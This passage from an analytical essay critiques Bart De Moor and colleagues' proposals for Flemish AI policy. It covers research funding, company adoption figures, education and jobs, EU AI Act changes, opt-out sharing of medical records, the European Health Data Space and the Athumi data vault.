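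He hoped the government formed after the 2024 election would do better. Its coalition agreement sets a goal of raising total research spending, public and private, to 5% of economic output, but that goal covers all of science. The OECD's July 2025 entry on the plan still lists its funding as 32 million euros a year. This is weak evidence that the freeze has continued, because the entry may just repeat the figure from the original plan.

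### How many companies use AI?

When De Moor and colleagues wrote their essay, only a quarter of Flemish companies used AI. Standaert and colleagues put the share at 32.1% in 2023 and 58.8% in 2025. They sampled 9,610 companies with at least five employees, received 2,915 usable answers, and weighted these by company size and sector. Companies interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, which would push the figure up somewhat.

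AI use has risen, but it is often shallow. In 48.9% of the companies that use AI, individual employees are the main driving force. Of the other companies using AI, about half have built it into their processes or expanded its use, and nearly all the rest are only experimenting. AI has therefore become part of the business through more than individual initiative in about 15% of all companies (58.8% × 51.1% × 50.3%).

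The plan probably deserves only a small part of the credit. Adoption also rose across the EU, from 7.7% of companies in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The Flemish figure is about three times as high, but the two are not directly comparable. The European figures exclude companies with fewer than ten employees, and they come from a survey held earlier in the year that mostly questions IT staff. Standaert and colleagues expect their method to give higher results. Still, the rise across Europe suggests that Flemish companies would have taken up AI in large numbers without a Flemish plan.

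In 2023, Van der Graaf and colleagues found no clear effect on adoption either. They could compare only the 2021 and 2022 surveys, and hardly anything changed between those two years. They correctly suspected that a turning point was near.

### Subscriptions instead of diplomas

A lack of knowledge and skills held companies back when De Moor and his colleagues wrote, and it still does. They attributed it to a shortage of trained people. Flanders and Brussels had more than 1,000 AI vacancies, but too few students specialised in AI. KU Leuven's advanced master's programme produced over 300 graduates a year, many of them from abroad. Elsewhere in Flanders, AI was a specialisation within engineering or computer science, and it attracted mostly men. De Moor and his colleagues suspect that the Netherlands has a better balance because its universities offer separate AI degrees.

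They argue that people will no longer graduate with knowledge that lasts a whole career. Instead of a single diploma, people therefore need "subscriptions" to education that bring them back for new courses when necessary. Flanders would first have to build the infrastructure for this, and universities would have to do much of that work. In 2023, De Moor spoke to the rectors of European research universities.

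On jobs, De Moor and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new technology destroys some work and creates other work. Before Watt's governor, children had to watch the steam pressure and turn the valves by hand. The governor ended that job, but an industry grew up to make regulators. Robots replaced people on assembly lines, but building the robots created other work. De Moor and his colleagues say the best guarantee for workers who lose out is the ability to learn something new.

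The governor is a convenient example, since nobody wants those children's jobs back. It doesn't show that there will be as many new jobs as old ones, or that the people who lose the old jobs can do the new ones. A 58-year-old bank clerk, for example, may not become a software developer, no matter how good the training course is.

Standaert and colleagues found that AI had had little effect on employment by mid-2025. But 51.5% of the companies using AI reported higher productivity among highly educated staff, while 21.4% reported it among less educated staff. Those gains could make highly educated workers more valuable, or allow companies to manage with fewer of them.

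De Roo and colleagues fear the second outcome. In 2021 the SERV, the advisory council of Flemish employers and unions, still thought people with little education ran the greatest risk and a higher degree offered the best protection. De Roo and colleagues think this no longer holds, because AI agents carry out whole chains of tasks on their own and so threaten graduates' office jobs, including entry-level ones. If they are right, De Moor's subscriptions won't be enough, because a course can't easily replace the first job in which a graduate would have learned the work.

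### The parliamentary warning of 2026

Stijn De Roo, Peter Van Rompuy, Robrecht Bothuyne, Loes Vandromme and Brecht Warnez filed their concept note on 1 April 2026. All five members belong to CD&V, the Christian Democratic party of the ministers De Moor used to work for. CD&V is in the governing coalition, so the warning that Flanders isn't prepared comes from within the majority. A concept note sets out ideas for new rules and doesn't bind the government.

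The members take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task a person can. They cite the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who expect some form of it within a few years. They aren't sure the companies will succeed, and they recognise the commercial interest behind such forecasts, but they think ignoring the forecasts would be unwise. De Moor's essay, by contrast, describes AI as still in its infancy.

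The members think research on agents is already covered, and point to FAIR's Situated AI challenge, which studies how autonomous systems coordinate and learn. They worry more about schools, the labour market and the step from research to products, where van der Graaf and colleagues had also found the plan weak. Among other things, they propose a regular survey of AI's effects on jobs, better traineeships for beginners, and a pay policy that spreads the gains. They also want test zones where companies can try out AI under relaxed rules. Flemish law already allows such zones, but none exist.

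According to the note, the government said in an earlier exchange with De Roo in parliament that it was looking into using European money to strengthen its support for companies that are slower to innovate. That might help small firms adopt existing AI, but it wouldn't prepare Flanders for agents or AGI.

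## What does he want from European rules and from data sharing?

De Moor accepts that governments have to regulate AI, but he thinks Europe sometimes regulates too eagerly and blocks useful applications. He and his co-authors want researchers to be able to use medical records unless the patient objects. The European Union chose roughly that arrangement in 2025. Athumi, the data company whose board he chaired, has been much less successful than this proposal.

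### The best pupil in the class

De Moor and colleagues worry about gaps in the law and ask for a balance between regulating AI and making its good uses easier. But they also repeat the old joke that the United States innovates, China copies and Europe regulates. They add that Europe is sometimes so desperate to be the best pupil in the class that it makes a full rollout of AI impossible.

When writing alone, De Moor seems less sure of the joke. In his November 2023 slides, he wrote "True ???" under it, after a long summary of President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government, so the United States was regulating too, at least until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

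The essay contains evidence against the complaint. In the survey of Flemish companies that De Moor and colleagues cite, data protection, unclear liability and ethical worries played a rather limited part in the adoption of AI, and a lack of skills mattered more. Both claims can be true, because companies that have never tried AI may not have got far enough to run into the rules. The effect of the rules also depends on the field. Privacy law hardly matters to a factory that uses a pump's readings to predict when it will fail, but it does matter to a hospital that needs its patients' records. The complaint therefore fits medicine and perhaps a few other fields, not AI as a whole.

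The AI Act was still a draft when they wrote, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It bans some practices, including social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The ban on social scoring covers much the same abuse as their example of the traffic offender who can't get a loan.

The EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk AI. *brAInfood*, a guide from Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, the legal and ethical centre that the Flemish AI plan funds, sets out the 2026 changes. The rules for uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. AI in machinery now only has to meet the safety rules for machines. These changes give companies more time and some of them less work, but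 most of the high-risk requirements remain.

One change lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data to find and reduce bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. De Moor lists the need for such data among the obstacles to fair AI. Nobody can check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. Another change is awkward for VAIA, because organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it and only have to support their learning.

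### Medical records unless the patient objects

De Moor and his co-authors write that sharing medical data has become almost impossible, partly because of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Of their examples, this one bothers them most, and it has little to do with the AI Act. A neural network that diagnoses cancer has to learn from the records of a large population, but most rules require patients to opt in, and few do. Belgian law presumes that people are willing to donate their organs after death unless they have objected, and De Moor and his co-authors want the same approach for medical records.

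The GDPR is a weaker obstacle than they suggest. It generally forbids the processing of health data, but it allows exceptions, including when the patient gives explicit consent and for scientific research that has a basis in European or national law and is subject to safeguards. Belgian hospitals already have to report cancers to a national registry without needing the patient's consent. Still, countries can add their own conditions, and a cautious hospital may insist on consent even where the law doesn't require it. A researcher who needs records from ten hospitals may have to persuade the lawyers at each one.

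De Moor's own research is also evidence against "almost impossible". He co-wrote a 2021 study, listed in KU Leuven's *International Journal Papers*, of how chronic illnesses accumulate in Belgian primary-care patients. Another paper from that year describes a method for cleaning up electronic health records, which suggests that getting permission to use data isn't the only problem. One of his slides lists technological cost, a lack of standards and a lack of confidence as the bottlenecks in data sharing, but doesn't mention the law.

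During the COVID-19 pandemic, he also worked mostly on combining data. In 2020 he and 22 co-authors published a paper on integrating data for a global COVID-19 strategy. In 2022 he was the last-named author, usually the senior one, of a paper on MIDAS, a European platform to help health authorities make policy. His spin-off UgenTec makes software that analyses PCR tests, which laboratories used to detect the virus. He doesn't seem to have modelled the epidemic itself. According to VUB, the consortium that set out to predict its spread came from the universities of Hasselt, Antwerp, Ghent and Brussels.

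The case for opt-out is stronger when it comes to who is missing from the data. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease. Under opt-in, 30% of the patients volunteer their records in the hope of better treatment, but only 10% of the healthy people do. The dataset then contains 30 patients and 990 healthy people, so the disease looks almost three times as common as it is (2.9% instead of 1%). Under opt-out, if 5% of each group object, 95 patients and 9,405 healthy people remain, and the proportion is still 1%.

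Opt-out can also skew the data. If the disease carries a stigma and 40% of the patients object, only 60 remain and the disease looks rarer than it is (0.6%), though that is still twice as many patients to learn from as under opt-in. Statisticians can correct such proportions if they know how often each group refuses, but they can't do much about a group that is almost missing from the data. De Moor's slides reproduce a comment from Nature, by Brooks Hanson and colleagues, with a real example. Some algorithms diagnose skin lesions less accurately in Black people because the training data came mostly from white people.

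The comparison with organ donation is less convincing, because an organ goes from a dead donor to one patient who needs it, while a medical record describes a living person and can be copied endlessly and used for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

Privacy advocates also object that silence isn't consent. De Moor and colleagues complain that citizens often know too little to make an informed choice under opt-in. But they would know just as little under opt-out, which merely shifts the burden of that ignorance from the researcher to the patient. A better defence of opt-out is that medical research benefits nearly everyone and the risk to each patient is small.

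That defence only works if people trust whoever holds the data. In 2021 the British government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records in England for research and planning. More than a million people opted out within a month, and the government postponed the plan. De Moor's slides cite a survey in which seven out of ten citizens didn't trust companies with their data.

### "A no-brainer"

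De Moor and colleagues call it a "no-brainer" that privacy and anonymity need an absolute guarantee. They say that adequate technical solutions exist but don't name any. Removing names from data isn't enough to make it anonymous. In a town of 20,000 people, date of birth and sex alone would single out about 70% of residents, assuming birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years.

With better methods, researchers can analyse records inside a secure computer system without taking copies away, or send a model to each hospital and train it there. Yves Moreau, for example, designs algorithms that protect privacy during the analysis of genetic data. These methods greatly lower the risk, but nobody can promise that it is zero.

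Ordinary carelessness may be the greater danger. Criminals attacked Clinical Diagnostics, a Dutch laboratory that handled tests for cervical cancer screening, and put some of the stolen medical data on the dark web. More than a million people received a warning, according to ccinfo.nl. In late 2026, news broke of a personal data theft that affected millions of people in Flanders. Drimble's *Containerhack* (2026) describes it as Belgium's largest data theft ever and one that a single software update could have prevented.

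Opt-in wouldn't have stopped either attack, but opt-out brings more people's records into research systems, including those of people who never considered the matter. Anyone who proposes opt-out should therefore give them a fuller account of the security than De Moor and his co-authors did.

### What the EU decided

The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space, which entered into force in March 2025, comes close to their proposal. Under the timetable adopted then, hospitals and other holders of health data must make most kinds available for research and certain other purposes from March 2029. Genetic data and some other kinds follow in 2031. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, which is what De Moor wants the records for.

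The regulation also sets out practical arrangements that the essay lacks. A researcher applies to a national body for a permit and then works on the data in a secure environment. The data are anonymous or, if the research requires it, carry a code instead of a name. Nobody may use them for advertising or to deny someone insurance.

The regulation goes further than De Moor and his co-authors did by allowing countries to let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out, for certain important public purposes. Opting out also doesn't affect permits that the national body has already granted. Patients therefore get a weaker guarantee than the absolute one in the essay, though probably a more realistic one. It is too early to say whether researchers will get their data any faster, which will depend largely on how quickly the national bodies handle applications.

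### Athumi and the missing vault

Athumi started from nearly the opposite principle. In its plan for the company, the Flemish government wanted to strengthen privacy through "active consent management", which would make people more aware of the data they share. De Moor can reasonably defend both approaches, because a temp agency wants to know about one named person, while a cancer researcher needs many records and no names. The two cases are harder to separate when the researcher works for a drug company.

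Athumi is a go-between for organisations that have data and organisations that want to use them. De Moor's slides describe two kinds of service. The first lets companies exchange data. For example, utility companies share the location of their cables and pipes so that builders don't dig through them. The second is a personal data vault for citizens, which uses Solid, a technology devised by Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web.

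Computable, a trade publication, described a pilot project with the temp agency Randstad in which job seekers could keep their diplomas in such a vault. In the Solid design, the agency's software requests access and reads the diploma from the vault once the job seeker agrees. The job seeker can later give another agency access to the same diploma, or withdraw access. Withdrawing access prevents further reading but doesn't erase any copy the agency has already made.

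Athumi reported that it had established itself in 2023 as a partner for data innovation in Flanders, but the vault has gone badly. According to Computable, Flanders was investing 20 million euros in Athumi and expected it to break even by 2026. Jan Jambon, then minister-president, called it a first for Europe and the world. In October 2026 the business newspaper De Tijd reported that Athumi still had no vault ready and that its losses were growing, according to Drimble's summary, *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026). The Randstad pilot evidently didn't grow into a vault for every citizen.

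This was partly foreseeable. Viaene (2022), in *A Flemish Data Utility Company*, welcomed the project but warned against underestimating its complexity. A vault is of little use until employers and banks accept it, and they have little reason to adapt their software until many people have one. De Moor's slides also advertise that Athumi has no business interest in the data itself, but a company that has to cover its own costs does have an interest in getting people to share more. De Moor still signed as chairman in the annual report that KU Leuven announced in August 2024, so he shares responsibility for at least the early years.

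### Niches instead of a European Google

De Moor and his colleagues are tired of what they call jeremiads about Europe having no Google or Amazon and about Flemish companies coming under foreign ownership. They would rather Flanders pick applications where it can excel, such as health care, ports and energy grids.

This is sensible for a small region. Flanders can't afford to build a leading general-purpose model on 32 million euros a year, but it has a large port, good hospitals and people who understand how both work. Imec, which De Moor and his co-authors describe as the world's largest independent research centre for nanotechnology, shows what a region can achieve in a niche. Foreign chipmakers need its research, so the dependence is mutual.

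Most niches offer less protection than that. Software for the port of Antwerp may run on an American model in an American company's data centre, and the owner can raise the price or cut off access. Even Athumi counted Microsoft among its partners. Models that anyone can download would help, because a hospital could run one on its own computers. De Moor asks in his slides whether to open the sources of AI but doesn't answer the question there.

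Specialising in a niche doesn't keep companies Flemish-owned either, as his own spin-offs show. According to his slides, the American company Agilent bought Cartagenia, and Germany's Software AG bought TrendMiner. The Irish firm Norkom bought Data4s and later became part of the British defence company BAE Systems. Such sales can be good for Flanders if the founders put the money and experience into new companies, but they don't give it more control over technology.

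### Military use and a voice in Europe

The case of Data4s, which made software to detect payment fraud, shows how easily civilian technology can pass to a defence company. De Moor and colleagues expect an arms race in AI and cybersecurity, if it hasn't begun already. They note that almost every system technology has had military uses, from dynamite to nuclear energy. They want a broad public and parliamentary debate about where Flanders stands, and think Flanders will probably have to rethink its naive attitude of "we don't take part in that".

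They don't say what should replace it. Someone who agrees with them could conclude that universities should do more defence research, or that universities should guard civilian research more closely. De Moor's slides touch on the second option, mentioning a European request that countries assess the risk of AI technology leaking abroad. The AI Act won't settle this, because it excludes systems made solely for military purposes. Although the army is federal, Flanders has choices to make here because it funds university research and issues its own arms export licences.

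De Moor and his co-authors also complain about how Belgium divides its powers. The federal government represents Flanders in Europe, while Flanders makes and funds innovation policy. They consider the agreements between the governments inadequate at a time when European rules and budgets for AI are becoming more important.

The complaint is fair but a little too sweeping. Under a 1994 agreement, regional ministers can take Belgium's seat at some meetings of EU ministers. But they have to defend a single Belgian position, which Flanders must first agree on with the federal government and the other regions. If they fail to agree, Belgium abstains. De Moor and colleagues propose no remedy. A stronger Flemish voice wouldn't necessarily bring lighter rules, because 26 other countries also have a say.
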